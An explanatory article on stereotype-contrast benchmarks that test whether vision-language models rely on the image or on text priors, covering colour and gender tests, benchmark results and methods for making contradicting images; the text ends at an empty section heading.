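# Stereotype-contrast benchmarks: testing whether vision-language models use the image

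## Why can an ordinary benchmark not show whether a model looked at the image?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text together and produces text or chooses among given words. Chatbots that accept photographs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, rely on these models. Researchers compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with an answer key. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy does not show whether an answer came from the image. Stereotype-contrast benchmarks, a family of tests dating from 2022 onwards, check for this.

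Suppose a benchmark shows a model a photograph of a yellow banana and asks, "What colour is this banana?" The model can answer "yellow" by using the colour in the photograph, or by ignoring the photograph and relying on the word "banana", since bananas are usually yellow. Either way the answer is the same and scores a point, so we can't tell from it whether the model looked at the image. Here, "looked" means only that the model's answer depends on what the image shows. The degree of that dependence is the model's visual reliance.

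### Where the guess comes from

A model's text prior is the answer it favours from the words alone. The model learns this prior in training from how often things go together, and it learns much of it before it receives any images. A common method, used in *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025), starts with a language model trained only on text. Engineers then attach a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and train a small connecting network to convert those numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words. Finally, they train the combined system on example questions and instructions. In the paper's default setup, the language model processed 30 billion word fragments before it received one million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples, about 1.5 million of which contained no image.

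A model can learn from text that bananas are yellow, without ever processing a picture of one. Text is an imperfect source for colours, though, because people seldom write down such obvious facts, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, measured this bias for objects with one dominant colour. The colour that Wikipedia mentions most often matched human judgement for only 35.5% of these objects, compared with 80.2% for labels that people had attached to photographs. Wikipedia's most frequent colour for penguins was blue, because "blue penguin" is the name of a species. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked large text-only models, including GPT-3, for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large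 models overcome some of this distortion.

In this field, "stereotype" covers more than social prejudice. *Controlling for Stereotypes in Multimodal Language Model Evaluation* (Malik and Johansson, 2023), which introduced the method with tests of object colour and gender, applies the word to anything with a highly skewed distribution of answers. Yellow for bananas is a stereotype in this sense, and so is "she" for nurses.

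The cutoff for calling a distribution skewed is a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues counted an object as having a single colour when that colour covered more than 80% of cases, which was true of 131 of the 355 objects they could compare with human judgements. Malik and Johansson suggest a continuous scale, such as entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. A guess is safer when entropy is lower. If 95% of bananas were yellow and 5% green, the entropy would be about 0.29 bits, while for a car equally likely to be any of four colours it would be 2 bits.

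### Why ordinary photographs hide the difference

A matching image is one in which the stereotype holds, such as a yellow banana. In a contradicting image, which many papers call counterfactual, the stereotype is visibly false, as with a blue banana. Anyone who collects photographs from the web or from people's albums will get far more matching images, because they are more common in the world. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, give the example of camels, which people mostly photograph in deserts. A model asked where camels live can correctly answer "desert" without using the picture.

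Some arithmetic shows how little accuracy reveals in this situation. Take a benchmark in which every question has a stereotyped answer. Suppose that a model uses the image on a share *r* of the questions and then always reads it correctly, and that on the rest it gives the stereotyped answer. On matching images it is right every time, whatever *r* may be. On contradicting images it is right only on the share *r*. If matching images make up a share *m* of the benchmark, then:

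accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

With *m* at 95%, a model that never uses the image scores 95% and a model that always uses it scores 100%. Ordinary mistakes, such as taking orange for red, could easily change a model's score by more than this five-point difference.

In early datasets of questions about photographs, many questions could be answered correctly without looking at the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured how often fixed guesses were right in VQA, the most widely used of these datasets. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many", and "yes" to 87% of those beginning "Do you see a". "Yes" was right so often because the people who wrote the questions could see the photographs and usually asked about things that were in them, such as a clock tower.

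Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observed in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that models overwhelmingly answered "2" to questions about number and "white" to questions about colour. Because the same answers were common in the training and test questions, this habit raised test scores, and a rising score could reflect either better use of images or better memory for common answers. Agrawal and colleagues then rearranged the data so that the common answers in training were no longer the common ones in the test. The winning system of the 2016 VQA competition scored 34% on the rearranged data, compared with 61% on the original.

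Balancing the answers in a dataset helps only up to a point, since roses in photographs are still mostly red. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) trained one model design twice, once on a balanced dataset and once on the raw, more skewed version. The two models' ordinary scores were close, at 60.7% and 59.8%, but on the rarest answers they scored 24.6% and 18.3%. Newer benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) withheld the images from six of them, and four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

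### Changing only the image

A stereotype-contrast benchmark asks the same question, word for word, about images that differ only in whether they match the stereotype. If a model asked for the color of a banana still answers "yellow" when the banana is blue, its answer did not follow the image.

Goyal and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem by asking workers to choose, for each VQA question, one of 24 similar photographs for which the right answer would differ from the original's. For 22% of the questions the workers marked the task "not possible", often because the object was too small or was missing from the similar photographs. In other cases the answer needed was too rare, and their example is a banana that is not yellow. So suitable natural photographs tend to be hard to find where the stereotype is strong, which is also where a second picture would be most informative.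 Stereotype-contrast benchmarks therefore seek out contradicting images deliberately or make them.

A full design can also include neutral items and blank images. A neutral item has no favoured answer, as with the colour of a car. A blank image, which is all black or noise, tests what the model answers when there is nothing to see. The table shows how two imaginary extreme models, one that uses only the image and one that uses only the text, would answer "What colour is this banana?" or "What colour is this car?"

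| Item | What the image shows | A model that only looks | A model that only reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image | A yellow banana | "Yellow" | "Yellow" |
| Contradicting image | A blue banana | "Blue" | "Yellow" |
| Neutral item | A red car | "Red" | The same guess for every car, such as "white" |
| Blank image | Nothing but black, with the question about a banana | "Black", or that there is no banana | "Yellow" |

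The matching image is the only one for which a model that uses the image and a model that relies on the stereotype give the same answer, and ordinary benchmarks are full of such images. *Seeing What Is Actually There*, a 2026 benchmark paper that pairs ordinary images with ones that contradict the stereotype, uses the ordinary image as an "answerability check", because a model that also fails on the yellow banana may have misunderstood the question or be poor at colours in general. The neutral item tests whether the model can name a colour when no stereotype helps or hinders it.

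The blank image reveals the text prior of the model under test, which may differ from the one the benchmark's designer assumed. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang et al., 2026) tested six models on its questions with no image and found that agreement between models on the expected answer fell below 80%.

The pairs give two measures. The contrast gap is accuracy on matching images minus accuracy on contradicting images. In the arithmetic with *r* and *m*, the gap equals 1 − *r*, so it does not depend on the mix of images in the benchmark. A prior-following error is a wrong answer on a contradicting image that matches the stereotype. For the blue banana, "yellow" is a prior-following error, while "green" is another kind of mistake.

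*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks the same multiple-choice question about both images in each of 300 pairs. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each scored 94.3% on the matching images, so an ordinary benchmark would have ranked them as equals. On the contradicting images, GPT-5.4 mini scored 53.3% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 71.7%, giving contrast gaps of 41 and 23 points.

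### Why the unusual case matters

Guessing from a text prior instead of looking at the image is hard to defend when someone takes a picture to find an exception. It does little harm when the photographs people submit have the same skew as the world, because the guesses will often be right, and the prior may be the best evidence available if a picture is dark or blurred. Guessing therefore seems acceptable for a task like sorting holiday photographs.

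Medical imaging is the clearest example. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused into one organ. Leaving other variants aside, a program that answered "two kidneys" for every scan would be right 99.8% of the time and would miss every patient with the condition. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. Average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. For patients with a single fused kidney, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. On the same material, three medical students scored 91.2% for typical anatomy and 83.0% for rare variants, which suggests that the rare images were somewhat harder to read, but not by nearly enough to explain the models' drop.

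Quality inspection has the same structure, since most parts that pass under a factory camera are sound. In one example from *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), three models correctly reported a visible chip in a bottle's rim. When the prompt also said that the rim had no chip, two of them switched to "no defect". For one of these two, Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of the right answer fell from 98.8% to 10.7%. This is only one bottle, and the misleading words were in the prompt, so the error doesn't demonstrate a text prior. But it does show that a model may fail to report a defect it can detect when text contradicts the image.

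### A matter of degree

Real models use the image only partly, so they fall between the two columns of the table. Ma and colleagues took the questions each model got wrong without the image and measured how often it gave the same wrong answer with the image. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 72% for a version of LLaVA-OneVision, the smallest model they tested.

The subject of the question also mattered in the same experiments. Models followed the image most readily on questions about physical properties and least readily on scientific and mathematical ones. One picture shows a boy who has written 110 as the answer to a sum that comes to 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most models answered 114. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) reports experiments that paired an image with conflicting text and made one of the two harder to read. How far models shifted towards the other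 source depended on the task, the form of the evidence and the model, and to a lesser extent on the wording of the prompt.

A single score for visual reliance can mislead. In the multiple-choice results of Chen and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 and Doubao Seed 1.8 have the same overall accuracy on contradicting images, 64.7%. On unusual attributes, such as colour and material, Kimi scored 69% and Doubao 54%. On unusual counts, such as a hand with six fingers, Kimi scored 47% and Doubao 71%. Which model appears to follow the image more closely therefore depends on whether the test covers attributes or counts.

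## How did the original colour and gender test work, and what did it find?

Malik and Johansson presented their test in December 2022 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. They knew of no earlier work that had systematically studied how stereotypes affect models combining language and images. They ran both the colour and gender parts on VisualBERT, LXMERT and FLAVA, three models from 2019 to 2021 that can't hold a conversation. These models' scores don't indicate how today's chatbots behave, but they do illustrate what the comparison can reveal.

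### Filling in a blank

All three models learned by predicting missing words, a training task that dates from the text-only language model BERT. Engineers hide about 15% of the words in a text, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. *BERT* (2018) gives the example "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" hidden. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one, and training raises the probability of "hairy".

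When a picture comes with the sentence, the model can use both to fill in a blank. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, give the example of a sentence with the word "carrot" missing. Many words could fit the sentence, but the picture shows which one is missing. A model does not always need the picture, though, because the text prior is sometimes enough. Tan and Bansal met a version of this problem when they started LXMERT from BERT's learned weights and training went worse than when they started from scratch. They think this happened because BERT can fill in blanks fairly well without learning any links between words and images.

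Malik and Johansson gave each model a picture and a sentence with a blank, such as "The color of this banana is ___", and took the most probable word as its answer. The models needed no further training because they had already been trained to fill in blanks.

### How the models take in pictures

VisualBERT and LXMERT depend on an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around the likely objects in a picture. For each picture, it passes them 36 boxes, each described by a list of 2,048 numbers.

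In *VisualBERT*, Li, Yatskar and colleagues (2019) feed these lists into a single network alongside the words. They started the network from BERT's weights and then trained it on about 100,000 photographs with five captions each. LXMERT has one network for the words, another for the boxes and their positions, and a third that combines the two. Tan and Bansal trained it on 9.18 million picture-sentence pairs, which used only 180,000 different pictures. About a third of the sentences were questions.

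FLAVA cuts the picture into small patches and processes all of them, rather than relying on an object detector to find objects. Like LXMERT, it has separate networks for pictures and words and a third to combine them. In *FLAVA*, Singh, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained it on 70 million picture-text pairs containing 68 million different pictures, almost 400 times as many pictures as LXMERT had. They also hid parts of the pictures during training, so the model had to predict missing patches as well as missing words.

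### Objects with a typical colour

The colour test builds on Memory Colors, a dataset that Norlund, Hagström and Johansson (2021) created in *Transferring Knowledge from Vision to Language* to test whether a model trained with pictures could express in words what it had learned from them. A memory colour is the colour people remember an object as having, even though individual examples vary. Eleven people picked one of 11 colours for each object, and Norlund and colleagues kept the 109 objects on which at least eight people agreed, including bananas, ravens, snow and fire extinguishers. All eleven agreed on 60 of these objects.

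The dataset came with one picture of each object in its typical colour. Malik and Johansson added a second picture in a different colour by searching Google Images and taking the first result. Most were natural pictures, such as unripe tomatoes or an orange sky, and a few had artificially altered colours. They also added 19 neutral objects, such as cars and houses. They tried both solid black images and white noise as blank images. The models behaved much the same with either, so the published results cover only the black images.

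Malik and Johansson also changed some of the wording used by Norlund and colleagues, who had tested models without pictures. Some of the original sentences asked for an object's "usual" or "typical" colour. The right answer to such a question about tomatoes is "red", even beside a picture of a green one, so Malik and Johansson replaced "The typical color of a tomato is" with "The color of this tomato is". They let the models answer with any word and counted an answer as right if it matched the colour on the label. Nearly all the answers seem to have been colours.

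### What the colour test found

| | VisualBERT | LXMERT | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching image: right colour | 23% | 72% | 74% |
| Contradicting image: right colour | 8% | 11% | 69% |
| Contradicting image: same answer as for the matching image | 50% | 76% | 6% |
| Black image: stereotyped colour | 28% | 69% | 8% |
| Black image: same answer as for the matching image | 41% | 87% | 8% |
| Neutral object: right colour | 0% | 47% | 89% |
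| Neutral object, black image: colour in the original picture | 0% | 5% | 11% |
| Neutral object, black image: same answer as for the original picture | 84% | 47% | 11% |

On the matching images, the number of objects that LXMERT and FLAVA got right differed by about two. On the contradicting images, FLAVA was right about 69% of the objects and LXMERT about 11%, so the contrast gap was 5 points for FLAVA and 61 for LXMERT.

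LXMERT mostly failed by repeating itself, giving the same answer to both pictures for 76% of the objects. It was wrong on only 28% of the matching images, so even if it repeated all of those wrong answers, at least 48% of its answers to the contradicting images were the stereotyped colour, which are prior-following errors. FLAVA repeated itself on only 6% of the objects but was wrong on 31% of the contradicting images, so in most of its errors it changed its answer, but to a wrong colour.

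LXMERT named the stereotyped colour 69% of the time when given a black image, and a picture of the actual object raised that by only three points. The text LXMERT learned from is probably enough to explain this. Hagström and Johansson (2022), in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?*, trained BERT on LXMERT's captions and questions without the pictures. BERT then did better than LXMERT on text-only questions about the Memory Colors objects. Norlund and colleagues had a similar result with other captions. BERT named 25% of the typical colours before training on the captions and 72% afterwards, the same score LXMERT reached with a matching picture. When the researchers removed the roughly 6% of captions that mentioned both a listed object and a listed colour, BERT's score fell to 46%.

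FLAVA answered "black" to 92% of the black images. Seven of the objects, including ravens and coal, are typically black, which probably explains most of the 8% of cases where its answer matched the stereotype. Malik and Johansson leave open whether "black" is a desirable answer, since the picture doesn't contain the object in the sentence. Black is also a colour, so when a model describes the black image correctly, its answer doesn't show what colour it would have guessed for the object. FLAVA may, for example, have had a strong text prior about bananas that this test could not reveal.

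VisualBERT did badly throughout. It scored 23% on the matching images, the same as a model that always answered "white", because 25 of the 109 objects are white. Malik and Johansson attribute its poor results to VisualBERT learning too little from pictures and mostly giving the answer BERT would give. Its contrast gap of 15 points is much smaller than LXMERT's only because it also got most of the matching images wrong.

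The results for the neutral objects help explain LXMERT's failure. The model named the right colour for nine of the 19, so it could sometimes read a colour from a picture. Replacing the picture with a black image changed its answer for 53% of the neutral objects, compared with 13% of the stereotyped ones. Malik and Johansson suggest that the model is more sensitive to the picture when it has no stereotype to rely on. VisualBERT, however, changed its answers less often for neutral objects than for stereotyped ones.

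### People and pronouns

The gender test has 50 sentences, each with a picture of a man and a picture of a woman. Nineteen describe activities more typical of men, 21 describe activities more typical of women, and ten describe activities that Malik and Johansson assumed to be neutral, such as eating, reading and clapping. They took the male and female categories from a British careers website that lists occupations by gender, so the categories reflect who does the jobs and not how often texts pair a job with "he" or "she".

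One of the female-coded sentences is "My therapist is very good, ___ helped me get myself together". Several words could fit, so the scoring uses two lists. The male list is "he", "male", "man", "men", "boy" and "his", and the female list is "she", "female", "woman", "women", "girl" and "her". An answer counts as male or female according to which list contains the most probable word. The published figures are the share of answers that were male. The last column here is the difference in that share between the two pictures, in percentage points. A model whose answers didn't depend on the picture would score 0, and one whose answers always matched it would score 100.

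| Sentences | Model | Male answers, picture of a man | Male answers, picture of a woman | Male answers, black image | Difference between man and woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male-coded (19) | VisualBERT | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| | LXMERT | 84% | 68% | 73% | 16 |
| | FLAVA | 84% | 32% | 84% | 52 |
| Female-coded (21) | VisualBERT | 71% | 81% | 86% | −10 |
| | LXMERT | 95% | 76% | 90% | 19 |
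| | FLAVA | 81% | 19% | 33% | 62 |
| Neutral (10) | VisualBERT | 60% | 70% | 60% | −10 |
| | LXMERT | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50 |
| | FLAVA | 90% | 10% | 50% | 80 |

The models ranked in the same order as in the colour test. FLAVA's answers changed most with the picture, LXMERT's changed much less, and VisualBERT's either didn't change or changed slightly in the wrong direction. Both LXMERT and FLAVA responded most to the picture when the activity was neutral. For LXMERT, the difference was 50 points on neutral sentences and under 20 on the others, as one would expect if a stereotype in the sentence competes with the picture.

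With a black image, FLAVA gave male answers to 84% of the male-coded sentences, 33% of the female-coded ones and 50% of the neutral ones. So the only model with clear gender stereotypes was also the one that followed the pictures best. A model with a strong text prior can still follow the picture when the two conflict. Malik and Johansson conclude that FLAVA falls back on stereotypes only when the picture is uninformative. That may be slightly too generous, because when shown a woman, FLAVA still gave a male answer to six of the 19 male-coded sentences, compared with four of the 21 female-coded ones and one of the ten neutral ones. These numbers are too small to settle the point.

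### Why the older models preferred "he"

VisualBERT and LXMERT mostly gave male answers whatever the sentence was about, although Malik and Johansson had expected them to answer "she" for female-coded activities. With a black image, LXMERT gave more male answers to the female-coded sentences (90%) than to the male-coded ones (73%).

Earlier work on text-only models helps explain this. In *Stereotype and Skew*, de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021) distinguished two kinds of gender bias: skew, a general preference for one gender, and stereotype, which they used in the narrower sense of a tendency to match the pronoun to the job. A model that wrote "he" for every nurse and every builder would have high skew but no stereotype.

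De Vassimon Manela and colleagues measured skew and stereotype using sentences with a blank for the pronoun, such as "The physician hired the secretary because ___ was overwhelmed with clients". Skew is the difference between a model's scores for male and female pronouns. Stereotype is the difference between its scores on sentences where the expected pronoun fits the job's usual gender and sentences where it doesn't. BERT had a skew of 43.8 points and a stereotype of 17.3. RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer on more data, had a skew of 9.2 and a stereotype of 32.8. The researchers think BERT's skew comes mainly from its training texts, which include English Wikipedia, where only 15.5% of the biographies are about women.

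VisualBERT started from BERT's weights, so it could easily have inherited the preference for "he". When shown a black image, it gave male answers for 89% of male-coded sentences and 86% of female-coded ones, which fits this explanation. The explanation doesn't apply to LXMERT, which Tan and Bansal trained from scratch. LXMERT's preference may come from the captions and questions it was trained on, or from the way the test sentences are written, and Malik and Johansson's data can't distinguish between these.

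Skew also distorts the contrast gap. With female-coded sentences, the picture of a woman is the matching image. LXMERT answered "he" most of the time, so its answer agreed with the picture in 24% of the cases with a woman and 95% of the cases with a man. The resulting gap of minus 71 points could be misread as LXMERT reading pictures better when they contradict the stereotype. The difference between the two pictures in the table avoids this problem, because a constant preference for one gender cancels out.

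### How firm are the results?

The main colour result is secure. If we treat the 109 objects as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on contradicting images runs from about 6% to 18% for LXMERT and from 60% to 77% for FLAVA. The gender groups are far smaller, so each sentence counts for ten percentage points in the neutral group and about five in the others. LXMERT's 50-point difference on neutral activities is therefore a difference of five sentences. Across all 50 sentences, changing the picture from a woman to a man gave a net gain of 31 male answers for FLAVA and 12 for LXMERT. This makes the ranking of the models much more trustworthy than any comparison between groups of sentences.

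Each item also had only one wording. Norlund and colleagues had tried 13 wordings on the same objects, and their trained models' accuracy varied across wordings with a standard deviation of roughly 5 to 11 points. Hagström and Johansson found that all the models they tested, including VisualBERT and LXMERT, were similarly sensitive to wording. Variation this large could not produce the 58-point difference between LXMERT and FLAVA on contradicting images, but it may explain FLAVA's own contrast gap of five points. Malik and Johansson acknowledge that using several wordings for each picture would have made their conclusions more reliable.

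Norlund and colleagues picked the matching colour pictures by hand to show the typical colour well, but used the first search result for each contradicting one. Some of the contradicting pictures may therefore be harder to read. This can't be the main reason LXMERT's accuracy fell so sharply, because FLAVA identified the colour correctly in most of the same pictures and LXMERT's errors so often repeated its earlier answers.

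The gender test has a deeper problem, because it isn't clear that the pronoun has to follow the picture. "This tomato" refers to the object in the photograph, but "My therapist is very good" doesn't establish that the person in the photograph is the therapist. She could be the patient speaking, in which case "he" would be a good answer. Malik and Johansson warn against reading these figures as accuracies. The figures measure only how strongly the picture influences the model's choice of word, not whether that choice is correct.

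An annotator judged from appearance whether each picture showed a man or a woman, without knowing how the people identified themselves. Malik and Johansson defend this by saying that they were testing sensitivity to pictures and needed clear-cut cases. They suggest that later work also examine how a model like FLAVA responds to people whose appearance is less clear-cut.

We can't tell from the test why FLAVA did better. Malik and Johansson contrast it, as a newer design, with the two older models that rely on object detectors. But FLAVA also learned from hundreds of times as many pictures, and its training included predicting missing image patches. The test compared only three models, and FLAVA differs from the other two in all these ways, so any of these differences could be the cause.

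### From two groups to a scale

Malik and Johansson proposed extending the test to more items, more models and more properties, such as shape, size and orientation. They also suggested that training on contradicting images might push models to rely on what a picture shows. The same comparison could work for language models that consult a database, where a right answer may come from memory rather than the database.

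Malik and Johansson's most interesting proposal is to use an entropy scale instead of dividing items into stereotyped and neutral. Bananas and tomatoes both count as stereotyped, although red is a much less reliable guess for a tomato than yellow is for a banana. The annotators' votes are little help in measuring this difference, since people can agree unanimously on an object's typical colour even if it often has another. With an entropy scale, researchers could check whether errors on unusual cases become more likely as the prior becomes more lopsided.

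Two studies from 2026 come close to this, although both measure how strongly the prior favours a particular answer instead of using entropy. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, gave five newer models pictures with incomplete captions. One caption reads "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". The words suggest volleyball, but the women in the picture are playing soccer. For each item, they first recorded the model's guess from the text alone and then calculated:

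strength of prior = *P*(guess) / (*P*(guess) + *P*(right word))

Both probabilities come from running the model without the picture. If it gave "volleyball" a probability of 60% and "soccer" 10%, the strength would be 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. If the two words were equally likely, it would be 0.5. Across 2,839 items, all five models answered correctly less often when the prior was stronger, as Malik and Johansson's proposal would predict. This held even after Fang and colleagues allowed for how much of the picture's relevant content the caption already described. However, the items are not matched pairs, and a word that is improbable in its sentence may also name something that is harder to recognise in a picture.

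The other study, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026), suggests that the relationship depends on the property. Models answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object had a certain attribute. Across 49 colour words, the strength of the prior correlated at 0.42 with the rate of false "yes" answers. For material words, such as "wood" or "metal", the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

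## How are contradicting images and fair questions made?

Malik and Johansson found images of green tomatoes and orange skies with an image search. Later benchmarks also test expectations that real things almost never violate, such as that a chicken has two legs, so their designers usually have to make the contradicting images.

Ideally, the two images form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ only in the property being tested. If a model correctly names the colour of a yellow banana but not of a blue one, and the pictures are otherwise identical, the difference in colour must be responsible. If the blue banana is also smaller and half hidden in a fruit bowl, any of these differences could explain the error.

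Chen and colleagues kept the composition, viewpoint, background and photographic style as similar as possible within each pair of images in CDH-Bench. But some expectations don't allow a true minimal pair. For example, one item shows a whale in a small fish tank, and a picture of a whale in the ocean necessarily has a different background.

### Six ways to get an image

Image search finds natural photographs, usually with no traces of editing. But two photographs from different places also differ in lighting, angle and background, so search works better when only the matching image comes from it. For *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) searched for pictures of objects in their usual colours on white backgrounds. They had GPT-4o score three candidates for each object and kept the best.

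They then made the contradicting images by recolouring. For example, a segmentation program marked a strawberry's pixels, and the researchers shifted their hue from red to blue while preserving texture and shading. The original and recoloured images are close to a minimal pair. The researchers chose each new colour from those that LLaVA-NeXT, one of the models they later tested, rated least likely for the object, and they avoided swaps between similar colours such as red and orange. Some of the resulting shades were still hard to name, and the models' errors were typically disagreements such as gold versus orange. Hue shifts also cannot recolour snow or coal, because white, grey and black have no hue.

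Local editing changes one part of a picture. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) generated side views of animals with Gemini 2.0 Flash and then instructed it to add one leg. They ran each edit four times, discarded failures such as animals with more than one extra leg, and kept one good image for each of 91 animals. Such an edit can alter other parts of the picture or merge the new leg with the one beside it.

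Text-to-image generation makes a whole picture from a description, so it can produce scenes that a small edit could not, such as gorillas living underwater. Lin and colleagues had a language model write descriptions that violate common sense and generated 18,000 candidate images from them. To get a matched pair, the designer has to generate a second picture, and two separately generated pictures rarely agree in every detail.

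Drawing images with code gives the designer the most control. Vo and colleagues wrote programs that draw flags, chessboards and Sudoku grids with one star, piece or row added or removed, so the right answer is certain. The method suits only subjects that are simple to draw, and the change may be hard to spot. An extra stripe on a flag touches its neighbours, which may explain why the models did worse at counting stripes than stars.

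The medical images in PriVE-Bench, the benchmark that Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, introduced, come from a sixth method. An MRI scanner can record the same slice of a brain with different settings, called sequences, and each sequence gives the tissues a different pattern of light and dark. Sun and colleagues used a public collection of scans from 1,251 patients with brain tumours. It includes two aligned sequences for each patient, T1 and T2-FLAIR, and a map of the tumour. They took the slice in which the tumour was largest and replaced the tumour's pixels in one sequence with those from the other:

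new image = (1 − *M*) × T1 + *M* × T2-FLAIR

*M* is 1 inside the tumour and 0 elsewhere. A pixel with a brightness of 0.3 in T1 and 0.8 in T2-FLAIR becomes 0.8 if it is inside the tumour and stays at 0.3 if it is outside. Swapping in the other direction gives a second image from each pair of scans, for 2,502 images in total. The main test used 125 images from each direction.

The question is whether the tumour region is consistent with the rest of the scan. The stereotyped answer is yes, because a real scan comes from a single sequence. No scanner would produce the altered image, and Sun and colleagues stress that the task is not diagnosis. The pair is unusually well controlled because the anatomy is identical in both versions. But the eight models they tested averaged only 53% on the unaltered scans, which suggests that many of their errors on the altered scans came from a general inability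 to read such images.

### Why people have to check the images

Image generators learn from web pictures and captions, which are skewed toward the usual version of a thing, so they tend to produce that version even when prompted for an unusual one. When Vo and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the normal four. For the car images, they generated the altered logos separately and placed them on the cars by hand.

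Chen and colleagues tried to overcome this with prompts that state the anomaly several times in different ways. For a hand with six fingers, such a prompt might say "exactly six", list the fingers from left to right and describe each nail. Even careful prompts can produce few usable pictures. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to get one for *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*.

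Failed images left in the benchmark can make a model appear to rely on its priors more than it does. Suppose 10% of the images labelled as five-ringed Audis actually show four rings. A model that reads every image perfectly would score 100% on the matching images and 90% on the contradicting ones. It would have a contrast gap of ten points, made up entirely of correct answers wrongly counted as prior-following errors.

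Automatic checks are risky because a vision-language model biased toward answering "four rings" may approve a picture with the wrong number of rings. Most designers therefore rely on people. Lin and colleagues had five human experts review 18,000 candidates, and the final benchmark has 4,698 questions. Vo and colleagues also tested whether people who had not made the images could see the anomalies. Participants who saw an animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time when it had an extra leg and 100% of the time when it didn't.

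### Gaps without a text prior, and priors without a gap

Even after human checks, editing artefacts, rather than a text prior, can produce a contrast gap or hide one. If a fifth leg is blurred and partly covers another, a model may count four because it can make out only four, and this error looks exactly like one caused by the text prior. Conversely, a recoloured object with an unnatural edge may stand out so much that the model names its colour more readily than it would in a real photograph. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such effects in their own images. One remedy is to make a harmless edit to the matching image with the same software, so that both versions have the same editing traces.

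Image style can also affect the results. If the matching images are photographs and the contradicting ones are cartoons, a model that is worse at cartoons will show a gap whatever its priors. Luo and colleagues found weak evidence that a cartoon style may instead make contradicting images easier. Their original images look like cartoons, and they remade a subset of 45 in a more realistic style. Four models' accuracy on the contradicting images stayed the same or fell by up to 4.4 points, while accuracy on the matching images barely changed. Perhaps a cartoon makes an odd scene less surprising, but the differences come from only a handful of answers.

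Small targets make stereotyped answers harder to interpret. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, the models answered correctly for 18% of the altered shoe logos and 0.4% of the altered car logos, probably because a badge takes up so little of a picture of a car. A model that can't make out the badge can reasonably guess the usual one, so its answer doesn't show what it would do if the badge were clear. Lin and colleagues excluded images in which the answer depended on something small or peripheral.

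High accuracy on the matching images doesn't show that a model can count the details in them. All five models in the main tests by Vo and colleagues answered every counting question about unaltered images correctly, but a model that knows the Adidas logo can answer "three stripes" without counting. A neutral item, such as a row of stripes that belongs to no brand, better tests whether the model can count at that size.

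Training on the test images is another source of error. If the matching images come from the web, the model may have learned them with their captions, which raises its score on that half of the test only. If the contradicting images later enter the training data, newer models can learn the unusual answers, and the gap between the two scores may shrink without any change in how the models use other images.

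A model might also have an advantage on images made by its own company's generator. Vo and colleagues compared model families and found no substantial advantage. GPT-4.1 gave the stereotyped answer for 89% of the logos made with GPT-4o, compared with 97–98% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a small advantage is possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the stereotyped answer for every animal image made with Gemini, so it had no advantage there.

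### What the wording gives away

The wording of a question can by itself push a model towards the stereotype. "How many legs does this animal have?" is neutral because it neither names the animal nor suggests a number. A designer might instead show a cat that is smaller than a mouse and ask "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", which suggests the usual relation.

Vo and colleagues object that earlier tests relied on questions that suggest the stereotyped answer. When a model gives that answer, we can't tell how much of the error comes from the conflict with the image and how much from the leading prompt. They also found that adding small hints, such as changing "the left shoe" to "the left Nike shoe", lowered accuracy across their tasks by 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 7.1 points for o4-mini.

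By this standard, "What colour is this banana?" isn't fully neutral either, because it names the banana. But naming the object lets researchers use a blank image to find the model's text prior. If the question says only "this animal", the model has to recognise a chicken in the picture before it can expect two legs. A stereotyped answer then shows that the model used the image to identify the animal but not to count its legs.

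Some designers deliberately mention the stereotype in the prompt. The main PriVE-Bench setting mentions the usual fact before asking the question, and Sun and colleagues call this a stress test. This is legitimate to measure, but the scores aren't comparable with those from neutral questions. A question's wording can also give away the right answer. Lin and colleagues give the example "What color is the green tiger in the image?", which a model can answer correctly without the picture.

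### One question, several images

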